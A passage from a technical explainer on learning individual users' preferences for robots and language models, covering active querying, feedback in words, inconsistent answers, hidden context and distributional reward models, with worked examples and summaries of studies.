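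Developers can also limit the search by using fewer candidates, a smaller λ or a planner that stays close to familiar paths. To choose the limit, they can ask people to judge the selected behaviour at several search strengths and stop where the ratings no longer improve. They can't find that point from the adapted reward, because its score keeps rising as the search gets stronger. Safety limits that no user's weights can change restrict the damage from remaining errors.

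## How few comparisons are enough, and which should be asked?

Every comparison takes someone's time, so it helps to know how much an answer can reveal. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from seeing the result of a fair coin toss.

### What one answer reveals

Suppose the coffee robot considers the host's weights, (2, 1), and the guest's, (1, 3), equally likely. It then has exactly one bit of uncertainty about the user. If a person picks the first of two options with probability p, the uncertainty about the answer, called its entropy, is

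H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question, also known as mutual information, is

gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

where both averages run over the possible users. H(average p) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The average of H(p) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's weights, since people don't choose the same way every time. The difference is what the answer can reveal about the user.

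| Question, as (speed, clearance) | p for host | p for guest | H(average p) | Average H(p) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.2) or B (0.5, 0.8) | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.954 | 0.855 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.984 | 0.683 | 0.30 |
| (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.005 |

Asking about A and B removes only a tenth of the uncertainty, because the host is almost indifferent between them. Asking about the extreme paths (1, 0) and (0, 1) removes three times as much, because the host and the guest have firmer, opposite preferences between them. If the user picks the fast extreme, the probability that they are like the host rises from 0.50 to 0.86. Picking A would raise it only to 0.74. The last question removes almost no uncertainty, because everyone prefers a path that is better in both respects.

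A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. Telling apart 1,000 equally likely kinds of people takes about 10 bits, so it needs at least 10 answers even if each gives a full bit, and more than 30 if each gives 0.30 bits.

Active querying uses this calculation to choose questions. The robot computes the gain for many candidate pairs, asks about the pair with the highest gain, uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities over the weights, and repeats. The driving method that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017 used a related criterion, the volume of possible weights that an answer would rule out.

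### Learning only what affects behaviour

Information gain counts uncertainty about every weight equally, whether or not the weight matters for the job. Suppose a robot learns someone's preferences in a kitchen and will then work in an office where every path is equally noisy. If a question about noise would yield 0.30 bits of information and one about clearance 0.20, the robot asks about noise, and the answer doesn't affect what it does in the office.

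Ellis and colleagues replace information gain with a score for how similar the remaining candidate rewards would be in use:

score(question) = E[f(w, w′)]

The average covers the possible answers and, for each answer, pairs of weight settings w and w′ drawn from the robot's updated beliefs. The function f measures how closely w and w′ agree, for example on the ranking of office paths. Two settings that differ only in the weight on noise already agree fully on that ranking, so the robot gains nothing by asking about noise. Information gain is a special case of this score in which f rewards certainty about the exact weights.

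In the simulated tests, programs answered the questions, and their answers matched the true reward about 95% of the time. In one test, the system learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about one type of robot arm, then applied the reward to another type. The method beat information gain in every test, and the largest reported improvement was 85%. Part of this advantage comes from examples of the setting where the reward would be used, which information gain did not receive. Providing these examples seems fair in practice, since a developer usually knows roughly where a robot will work.

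### Asking only when the answer could change the action

A question can reduce uncertainty about weights that matter without helping with the current decision. If the robot considers the host's and the guest's weights equally likely, path A has an expected reward of 1.75 and path B has 2.35, so the robot takes B. It should switch to A only if the probability of the guest's weights falls below 12.5%. Even the 0.30-bit question can lower that probability only to 14%, so the robot takes B whatever the user answers.

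Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, let a robot ask questions while it works, but only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold c. The benefit, called the expected value of information, is

value = E[best expected reward after the answer] − best expected reward now

(The formula printed in the paper takes the best action separately for each possible user before averaging, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

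In the kitchen, both questions are worth 0 if the robot starts with equal belief in each set of weights. If it instead starts with a probability of 0.8 for the host's weights, asking about A and B is worth 0.03 and asking about the extremes is worth 0.08. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot could ask only about the extremes.

The calculation covers only the next question, so a robot that relies on it can ask too few. Under equal belief, a single question about the extremes is worth nothing, but two in a row are worth 0.04, because two answers favoring speed would be enough to make the robot take A.

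Myers and colleagues tested the method with 22 people, who answered questions from a simulated car on a crowded highway, such as whether to slow down or change lanes. The car's training had already covered many combinations of preferred speed, lane and following distance, so the answers were needed only to identify which combination matched each person.

| Rule for asking | Questions | Repeated questions | Deviation from preferred speed | Rating for asking at important points (of 7) |
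|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.24 | 0.00 | 7.9% | 5.32 |
| High uncertainty | 10.33 | 8.51 | 14.7% | 4.00 |
| Random times | 8.81 | 1.03 | 11.3% | 4.23 |

Most of the questions selected by the uncertainty rule were repeats on consecutive steps, so a simple ban on repeats might have closed part of the gap. The method also assumes that people answer immediately, which is unrealistic for a driver deciding whether to overtake.

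### Questions that show progress

People also judge a robot by the options it shows them. The most informative options tend to be ones the robot currently scores as equal, because it can't predict which one the person will choose. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that as the robot's estimate approaches the person's true preference, the options it asks about have rewards close to zero. The person therefore keeps seeing mediocre behaviour even while the robot is learning.

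An alternative is CMA-ES, an optimisation method that draws candidate behaviours from a bell curve and moves the curve towards those the person ranks highest. The candidates improve from round to round, but they are often so alike that people struggle to rank them. Dennler's team combines the two ideas in CMA-ES-IG. It draws many candidates from the bell curve, sorts them into a few clusters and shows the person the centre of each cluster, so the options are fairly good and easy to tell apart.

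In simulations with 100 users, each ranking four options in each of 30 rounds, the best method depended on the number of features. Each method's score was the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, averaged over the rounds, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 |
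| 16 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 |

With 32 features, finding a question by information gain took 6.3 seconds, compared with 5 milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

Fourteen people then taught two real robots by ranking three movements at a time. One was an arm that handed over objects, and the other was a small tabletop robot that expressed emotions through gestures. Participants rated how well the robot adapted on a scale from 0 to 8, giving CMA-ES-IG 5.18, CMA-ES 4.69 and information gain 4.48. They also ranked the three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), and the averages, in the same order, were 1.48, 0.89 and 0.63.

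The real robots used only four and six features, and with so few features, information gain had learned the weights more accurately in simulation. The study measured people's impressions but did not independently measure accuracy, so participants may well have preferred the method that learned their preferences slightly less accurately. That method could still be the right choice for a home robot, because someone who sees no progress may stop answering.

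### Active querying for language models

The evidence for all these methods comes mainly from robots. Ellis and colleagues also ran one test on text, learning a reward for writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and applying it to a philosophy forum. Their method again beat information gain. But the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked measures such as readability and sentiment, and programs with 50 random sets of weights answered the questions. The result shows that the method works on features of text, but it doesn't show that the method can choose good questions for a neural reward model.

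Information gain is easiest to compute for reward models that describe each user with a few weights over fixed functions. PReF, for example, chooses its questions to reduce uncertainty, but its test with volunteers can't show how much this helped. Information gain is harder to compute for a model that reads the feedback history as text, because the model has no explicit probabilities over user weights.

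The ideal question is also harder to construct for language models. A robot's planner can search for a path with nearly top speed and no clearance, but a language model may not be able to write two answers that differ in only one learned feature. People take longer to read two essays than to watch two short movements, so the best measure of a question may be the bits of information gained per minute rather than per question.

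### Answers in words

Allowing richer answers is another way to learn more from each question. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) show the user a single movement and ask how to improve it. The user might tell the robot to move farther from the stove. If there are three features and the user can ask for more or less of each, there are six possible requests, so each answer can carry up to 2.6 bits.

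The system first learns from pairs of movements with a sentence describing how they differ. It turns movements and sentences into vectors, so that adding the vector for "move faster" to a movement's vector gives the vector of a faster movement. When a user makes a request, the system adds its vector to that of the movement just shown, which gives an imaginary improved movement. It then trains the reward with the Bradley–Terry loss on two kinds of comparison:

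- The imaginary movement should beat the one the user saw.
- It should also beat the imaginary movements that other requests would have produced, because the user presumably asked for the most important change.

Ten people used the system to teach a robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 requests in words and, separately, 20 ordinary comparisons. In surveys, the version with words scored 23.9% higher on average. Requests took 11.3% less time than comparisons, even with typing, because users watched one movement instead of two. Nine people found requests time-efficient, and only one said so of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, while six found requests convenient.

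Yang and colleagues told everyone to avoid the pan, so only the preferred speed was personal. They also chose the movements at random for both methods, so the study doesn't show whether words would beat comparisons selected for information gain. Oddly, the average rating of the robot's best movement dropped between the fifth and tenth requests, which may be due to chance in such a small group.

### Asking which features mattered

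A choice is also more informative if the person says what it was based on. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks people which of two options they prefer overall, which they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered for the choice. The questions about single features resemble Forsey-Smerek's contextual feature queries.

The system assumes that features the person didn't mention are irrelevant to that choice. It swaps their values between the two options and keeps the label, which creates new training comparisons without asking the person anything more. If two of six features mattered and the options differ on the other four, one answer yields 15 extra comparisons. All 15 express the same claim that those four features don't matter, so they don't count as 15 new pieces of evidence.

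That claim can be false. Suppose the host picks a path that is better on speed, clearance and keeping the cup level, which contribute 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to the margin. The host mentions only speed, the biggest reason. The swap reverses the other two contributions, so the margin becomes 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1. The host would now slightly prefer the other path, but the training label still favours the first.

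Thirty-six people tried the method on a game about choosing mushrooms with six features. Each person answered 30 questions of one type, with 12 people assigned to each of the three types. The full method learned more accurate rewards from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, especially when only one or three features mattered. Participants followed assigned reward functions, so they knew exactly which features counted, whereas people are often less clear about the reasons for their own tastes.

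In the study, the full method did not take significantly longer than plain comparisons, but asking about every feature without the question about reasons did. This is surprising because the full method includes everything in the shorter version and also asks for a description. With 12 people per group, differences between the groups may explain the result, and the full method could require more extra effort than the study suggests.

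### Reasons that rule out a coincidence

Comparisons alone can't separate two features that always occur together, such as a path's quietness and its distance from the laptop. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ReCouPLe, which attaches a reason, such as "because it avoids collisions", to a comparison.

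A language model turns the sentence giving the reason into a vector, and ReCouPLe splits each movement's vector into a part along that vector's direction and a remainder. Training requires the part along the reason to explain the choice. In the stricter version, the remainder should also give both movements the same reward, so that it can't explain the choice instead.

In the main test, simulated robots had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, so a reward model could succeed using colour alone. The team then swapped the colours. With two training tasks and 1,000 comparisons for each, pairwise accuracy on picking up the larger cube was 60% without reasons and 82% with them. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons, which suggests that developers could ask for a reason occasionally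 instead of every time. The benefit was less consistent with four training tasks, where adding reasons was associated with a rise from 71% to 77% on picking but a fall from 91% to 86% on pulling.

Programs generated all the choices and reasons. In the cube test, the reason was always that the cube was larger, which is about as clear as an explanation can be. A real person might give a vague reason, or a plausible one that had little to do with the choice.

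ReCouPLe can also transfer preferences between tasks, because a reason such as "keeps a firm grasp" means much the same in all of them. After training on 6,000 comparisons from three tasks, it reached 66% accuracy on a fourth task without any comparisons from that task. A model trained without reasons reached 55%, only slightly better than guessing.

### Learning from answers that nobody has judged

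A language model can easily produce any number of answers, but each judgement takes a person's time. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pool of answers that no user has judged. It predicts whether each user would like each answer, then trains the reward model on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were real judgements.

Each answer in the pool stands alone, with no second answer to the same prompt. This is a problem because comparisons leave scores for different prompts on different scales. A model might give the preferred and rejected answers 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any cutoff between 1 and 100 would accept both answers to the first prompt and reject both answers to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

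penalty = ((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)²

This pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, so in the example the scores in both pairs would ideally become 0.5 and −0.5. But if both answers to a prompt are bad, the penalty still pulls the better one's score above zero.

PerSPL then works in rounds:

1. It trains the reward model on the real comparisons.
2. For each user, it fits a curve that converts scores into the probability that an answer with that score was a chosen one.
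3. It labels the pool answers with a high probability as liked and those with a low probability as disliked, and leaves out the rest.
4. It trains a fresh reward model on the real comparisons and the pseudo-labels together, then repeats the process from the second step.

With 12 comparisons from each new user on Chatbot Arena, PerSPL reached 81.0% accuracy. LoRe, which has the same architecture but doesn't use the pool, reached 78.4%, and a single shared model reached 78.1%. For new users on the Reddit summaries, PerSPL beat the best other method by only 0.3 to 0.7 points. The gain therefore seems real but small, and its size depends on the data.

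A wrong pseudo-label can reinforce itself. Suppose a reader has picked several short answers that also happened to be casual. The model learns to score casual answers highly and gives a long, casual one a 90% chance of being liked. PerSPL turns this into a definite "liked". In training, the push on the score is the label minus the predicted probability, here 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the 90% were accurate, real labels would push the score up by 0.1 nine times out of ten and down by 0.9 once, which cancels out. The pseudo-label only pushes it up. In the next round, the model scores casual answers even higher, so more long, casual answers pass the threshold and add to the error.

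PerSPL partly protects against this by starting each round with a newly initialised model, keeping the real comparisons in the loss and fitting the probability curves only to real answers. But 12 comparisons provide just 24 scores for a user's curve, and the model has already trained on them. It will tend to separate their chosen and rejected answers too cleanly, which makes the curve overconfident. A safer design would keep a few of each user's comparisons out of training and use them only for the curve, though with only 12, this would noticeably reduce the training data.

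### How many answers before adaptation helps?

Several methods reportedly benefit from 5 to 20 answers, while others need hundreds. The table lists the number of answers used for each reported gain and the preparation each method required.

| Method | Answers about the new user or task | Preparation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated features | 5 comparisons | 100 questions about one feature | 80.2% accuracy, against 65.3% for the best baseline |
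| Weighting earlier users (app screens) | 8 comparisons | 600 comparisons from each earlier user | 62.1% accuracy, against 61.1% with no answers |
| HyRe | 10 comparisons per test set | A reward model with 100 heads | 89.7% accuracy, against 88.4% |
| PerSPL (Chatbot Arena) | 12 comparisons | 25 comparisons from each training user and a pool of answers | 81.0% accuracy, against 78.4% for LoRe |
| PReF | 15 comparisons | Simulated users, with 50 judgements per prompt | Volunteers preferred its answers 67% of the time |
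| Requests in words | 20 requests | 321 movements and 496 sentences | Higher ratings than with 20 comparisons |
| Meta-learned robot rewards | 36 to 100 comparisons | 1.5 million comparisons labelled by a program | One user taught four simulated tasks |
| ReCouPLe (cubes) | 1,000 comparisons per task, with reasons | A pretrained language model | 82% accuracy, against 60% without reasons |

These numbers don't show which method needs the fewest answers. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 kinds of people, so most of what a model predicts about someone after five answers must come from what it learned beforehand. The user of calibrated features has already answered 100 other questions, while HyRe's user has answered none. A method that learns a reward almost from scratch will need more answers than one that only has to match the user to a known type.

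Answers also differ in information and effort. A typed request can carry more information than a choice between two paths, and choosing between two long texts takes more effort than either. A simulated user may follow a single rule with few mistakes, so ten of its answers can be more informative than ten from a person. The baseline matters too, because a good shared model leaves little room for improvement. A useful test would use the same people and the same questions for every method and report accuracy after 0, 5, 10 and 20 answers. The result with 0 answers is the most important, because without it readers could mistake a strong shared model's accuracy for fast adaptation.

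## What if a person's answers are inconsistent?

Suppose the coffee robot asks the host to choose between paths A and B on two mornings, and the host picks A on the first and B on the second. An ordinary reward model would move the margin between the two paths towards zero. Whether that is right depends on why the answers differ.

The host may have slipped and pressed the wrong button, or the two paths may be nearly tied. The host's margin between A and B is only 0.2, so under the Bradley–Terry model two answers to this question will differ 49.5% of the time even if the host never slips.

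The robot may also not know something the host took into account, such as how full the cup was, in which case both answers were right. Or a spill between the two answers may have changed the host's preferences.

The remaining cause is a cycle, which needs at least three options. Suppose path A ranks first on speed, second on quietness and third on clearance. Path B ranks first on clearance, second on speed and third on quietness. Path C ranks first on quietness, second on clearance and third on speed. If the host always picks the path that is better on at least two of the three features, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

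### How often people reverse themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of the pairs. The rate was 59% when they had first rated one answer slightly better and 74% when they had rated it much better. Some of the other second judgements may have been "about the same", so people may have reversed their preferences less often than these figures suggest. Near-ties seem to explain only part of the inconsistency, since people also failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

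If people had to pick a side each time, 68% agreement between a person's two answers to the same question would fit someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a model that correctly identified everyone's favourites would then predict only 80% of single answers.

Ratings have similar problems. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM user who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. An example of a constructed preference is that a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive another.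 Non-attitudes resemble near-ties, while constructed preferences resemble cases of missing context. However, the classification relied heavily on the content of each exchange, so trivial exchanges produced only non-attitudes partly by definition.

Inconsistent answers don't always cancel out. In PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in scores may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

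Some reversals may reflect real changes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study where people chose between patients on ten occasions over two weeks. Models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) has a design that can help separate change from noise. Its 1,410 participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and six of the choices came up twice within each of five sessions. Reversals within a session are mostly noise, because preferences have had little time to change. If people reverse themselves more often between sessions than within them, the excess suggests that their preferences or circumstances changed.

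### What a cycle does to the fit

Suppose path A beats path B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each path's total predicted wins match its total observed wins. A wins with probability 0.7 against B and 0.3 against C, which adds up to 1.0, and the totals for B and C are the same. Equal rewards predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for each path, so they fit best, and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair.

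It would make the same predictions for someone who answers by tossing a coin, and no model could do better for that person. But for the person whose preferences form a cycle, a model that stored each pair separately would be right 70% of the time.

But one cycle in the data is weak evidence that the person's preferences are cyclic. Someone who answers all three questions at random produces a cycle 25% of the time, and someone with this real cycle produces one 37% of the time. The robot would have to repeat each question many times to tell the two cases apart.

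### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or the day of the week. Their main theorem shows that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats each of the others. The theorem assumes that the model can give every option any score and is trained on unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. The result holds because fitting the model matches win totals, as in the cycle.

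This ranking can be wrong even when most choices agree with the correct ranking. Suppose the host is in a hurry on 60% of mornings, and the robot cannot detect this. Each morning, the host picks the path with the higher reward.

| Path | Reward in a hurry (60%) | Reward otherwise (40%) | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
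| Wide | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The direct path has the highest average reward and wins 60% of its comparisons with either alternative. But the middle path always beats the wide one, so its Borda count is higher than the direct path's. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for the direct path, 1.55 for the middle path and 0 for the wide path, so the robot takes the middle path. If the robot had never asked about the wide path, the direct path would have had the higher fitted reward.

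A better fitting method can't solve this in general, because different rewards can lead to the same choices. If the direct path were worth 1.2 to a hurried host instead of 3, every choice would stay the same, but the path's average reward would be only 0.72 and the middle path really would be the best. Unlimited data wouldn't help either, as with comparisons pooled from different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for hidden context in general.

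### Predicting a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning (DPL), their proposed remedy, predicts a range of rewards for each option. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing a over b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function in the usual loss.

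In the host's case, suppose the direct path has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 10, while the middle and wide paths have means of 0.05 and −0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The direct path then has about a 60% chance of beating either alternative, and the middle path has an almost 100% chance of beating the wide one, which matches the host's choices. The direct path now ranks first, and its large spread suggests that something unmeasured affects its value. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the spread, because too few answers didn't cause it.

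Siththaranjan's team tested DPL on chatbot data in which half of the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The model wasn't given the criterion used for each comparison. The team measured r², the share of the variation in reward that the answers explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The corresponding values for a second version of DPL were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so a single r² is hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

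The team also used the spread to make the model more cautious about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking answers by their mean reward under DPL raised that rate to 30.5% and 32.1% for the two versions. Ranking them by the 1st percentile of their predicted rewards lowered it to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than for the ordinary model.

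The same caution would serve the host badly, because the direct path ranks last at the 1st percentile although it is the best on average. If the robot can measure the missing fact, it is better to include that fact in the reward, as calibrated features do with the stove's heat. A large spread doesn't show which fact is missing, and slips can also increase it.

### Allowing for slips

A simple way to model slips is to assume that a person gives the opposite of their intended answer with a fixed probability ε:

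P(person answers A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(margin)

Suppose the margin is 4 in favour of A, but the person answers B. If only the margin is being fitted, a gradient step on the ordinary loss lowers it by 0.98 times the step size. With a slip rate of ε = 0.1, the step lowers it by only 0.12 times the step size, because the answer is more likely to be a slip. This approach assumes that slips are equally common on easy and hard questions, and it responds slowly if the person has really changed their mind.

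Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, set a limit on the number of errors instead. Their method, ANOLE, asks ten questions to identify a simulated robot's task from a pool of candidates, and allows for two wrong answers. It weights each candidate by the number of ways the remaining questions could be answered without the candidate contradicting more than two answers in total. With five questions left, a candidate that fits every answer so far has a weight of 1 + 5 + 10 = 16, for zero, one or two further errors. A candidate that contradicts one answer has a weight of 6, one that contradicts two has a weight of 1, and one that contradicts three is eliminated. ANOLE looks for the question whose two possible answers split the total weight most evenly.

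Without flipped answers, ANOLE did as well as a search that ignored any candidate after one mismatch. When a program flipped each answer with probability 0.2, ANOLE lost much less performance. At that rate, ten answers exceed the limit of two errors 32% of the time. In a test with human feedback, the error rate was only 6.2%, which would exceed the limit in about 2% of runs. But the participant judged movements against an assigned goal. People who judge by their own tastes will also face near-ties, and ANOLE counts a mismatch on a near-tie as a full error.

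*Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (Masti, Basciani and colleagues, 2025) uses slack terms to learn a cost function for assigning patients to hospitals. Each comparison requires the chosen plan to cost at least δ less than the rejected one. The slack is how far a comparison falls short of this requirement, and training keeps the total slack small. Without slack, no cost function could satisfy two contradictory answers about the same pair.

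The slack method keeps little information about how consistent a person is. Whether someone picks A in six answers out of ten or in nine, the total slack is smallest when the margin is exactly δ. The fit can therefore rank the options but can't predict how often the person will choose each one. The team's demonstration used preferences generated by a fixed formula, so it didn't show how well slack handles contradictions from real people.

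Pooling the answers of similar users, as Kim and colleagues do in PREC, also reduces the damage from slips. This works if people slip independently, but not if a confusing question leads the whole group to make the same mistake.

### Allowing "no difference"

When two options are nearly tied, the interface can let people say that they see no difference. That answer can then count as half a win for each option, which moves the two options' rewards closer together.

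*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of answers and could say that neither was better. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite answers on only 4.5%. Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether there was any difference. The test compared groups, so it doesn't show how often one person would reverse an answer.

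*Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes MultiPref's strength ratings, which separate slightly better answers from significantly better ones and allow ties. Developers can use these ratings to give slight preferences less weight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained only on strong preferences, which were 291 of its 673 judgements. Its model therefore learned nothing from mild preferences, although those are common in everyday use.

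Counting "no difference" as half a win assumes that the two options have equal rewards, but people may also give this answer to save effort or because the options are hard to compare. Response times, where available, can serve as a partial check. Under the drift-diffusion model, which *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also uses, people take longest to decide when the rewards are nearly equal, so a quick "no difference" may be less reliable evidence of equal rewards.

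### Discounting old answers

If preferences drift, recent answers should count for more. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) describes an exponentially weighted loss that gives an answer t steps old a weight of γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. When γ is below 1, the weights add up to at most 1 / (1 − γ), so the fit effectively uses about 20 answers with γ = 0.95 and two with γ = 0.5.

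Sports ratings also use scores that change over time. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) notes that such a model underlies Glicko, a rating system for players. Discounting older answers suits gradual change, such as a player slowly improving, but after a sudden change it keeps using outdated answers for a while. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) looks for the time of such a change. A robot that found that time could discard the person's earlier answers.

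### When cycles are real

DPL's bell curves can't represent a cycle, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the scalar reward with a preference function. It takes two options and returns a value that shows how likely the first is to win, so it can represent a cycle in which each option has a 0.7 probability of beating the next.

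When preferences form a cycle, no single path is best. Swamy and colleagues aim for the minimax winner, a mixture of options that no alternative beats more than half of the time. In the example, the robot takes each path a third of the time. Against path A, the mixture wins with probability (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.5, and the probability is the same against B and C.

Their algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), rewards each attempt a policy makes according to how many of the policy's recent attempts it beats. In one test, three simulated groups each had consistent preferences, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO found almost exactly the right mixture of options, while a policy trained with a reward model typically settled on one. When a program flipped answers at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. The team attributes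 the worse results to the reward model averaging out noise.

A preference function also takes more data to fit than a scalar reward, because ten options have 45 pairs to estimate but only nine independent reward differences. When one user has given only a handful of answers, an apparent cycle is weak evidence that their preferences are cyclic, and a scalar reward is usually the safer choice. Even if the cycle is real, the user may not want a robot that picks its path at random each morning.

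### One contradictory answer in five

Suppose the robot asks a person five times to choose between the extreme paths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The person picks the fast path four times and then the slow one. Someone with the host's weights picks the slow path 27% of the time, so the fifth answer may be noise. Someone who has just moved to the guest's weights picks it 88% of the time, so it may also be the first sign of a change in preferences.

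A discounted version of Bayes' rule shows what different forgetting rates do here. Let L be the log-odds of the host's weights against the guest's, starting at 0. After each answer, the robot updates it:

L ← γ × L + ln(P(answer | host) / P(answer | guest))

A fast answer adds 1.81 and a slow one subtracts 1.19. The robot makes a trip after each answer. As before, it takes path A only if the probability of the host's weights is above 87.5%. The table shows this probability and the path for slow forgetting (γ = 0.95) and fast forgetting (γ = 0.5).

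| Answers so far | Slow forgetting | Fast forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Four fast | 0.999, path A | 0.97, path A |
| Four fast, one slow | 0.995, path A | 0.63, path B |
| Four fast, one slow, one fast | 0.999, path A | 0.89, path A |
| Four fast, two slow | 0.98, path A | 0.28, path B |
| Four fast, three slow | 0.92, path A | 0.16, path B |
| Four fast, four slow | 0.75, path B | 0.12, path B |

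If the fifth answer was noise and the next one is fast again, fast forgetting leads to one trip on path B, a loss of 0.2 for the host. If the fifth answer was the start of a change and the slow answers continue, slow forgetting leads to three trips on path A. Each is a loss of 1.4 for someone with the guest's weights, or 4.2 in total. In this example, fast forgetting is the better choice if the probability of a change is above about 5%.

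Over a longer period, fast forgetting makes the robot erratic. If it asks before every trip and the host's preferences never change, it still takes path B on about 39% of trips. This does the host little harm here because the host likes A and B almost equally, but it would matter more if the host strongly preferred A.

A robot can also estimate the probability of a change directly. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the host switched to the guest's weights just before the fifth answer. Bayes' rule raises this to 15% after one slow answer, 36% after two and 65% after three. If a fast answer follows the first slow one, the probability falls to 3%. One contradictory answer is therefore only weak evidence of a change, and it makes sense to ask again before changing much.

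The robot should repeat the question without showing the earlier choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 people and 200 trials in which the researchers swapped the chatbot answer a participant had chosen for the one they had rejected. Even participants who later described the swap in a questionnaire had missed most of the swaps in their own trials. Someone who is shown a choice they made by mistake may therefore confirm it.

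The robot could also ask what was different this time. If the host wants the slow path whenever the cup is full, no forgetting rate will help, because the robot will keep adjusting to the last cup even when the next one is different.

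## How well does adaptation work for real people?

In many experiments on adaptation, programs that follow a rule supplied the answers instead of people. These programs are easier to predict than people who contradict themselves, so the same accuracy can mean different things in different tests. The table lists the tests that language-model researchers commonly use.

| Test | Who the users are | Where their preferences come from |
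|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | Two or four invented types | GPT-4's ratings of one quality, such as honesty |
| PersonalLLM | Invented users | A weighted sum of ten existing reward models |
| PRISM | About 1,300 people | Their choices in their own conversations |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 paid raters | Their choices between two summaries of a post |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 people who each asked a question | Written criteria for what each person wanted |

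The simulated users never contradict their own preferences, so a perfect model would score 100%. It would score lower with real people, about 80% if they change their answers as often as people did in the test with a three-day gap.

PRISM and Reddit TLDR both record choices made by real people. PRISM includes many people, but each contributed only about six conversations. The Reddit raters judged about 3,750 pairs each, but they were paid to judge strangers' posts, so they may differ more in how they read the instructions than in taste. The results for new raters come from only 20 people.

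### Nine methods on invented users

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared P-TTT, which writes the labels of past comparisons into some of the model's weights, with eight other methods. They used two small language models, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). The personalised methods had four past comparisons to learn from in each case. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, with the smaller model's result first.

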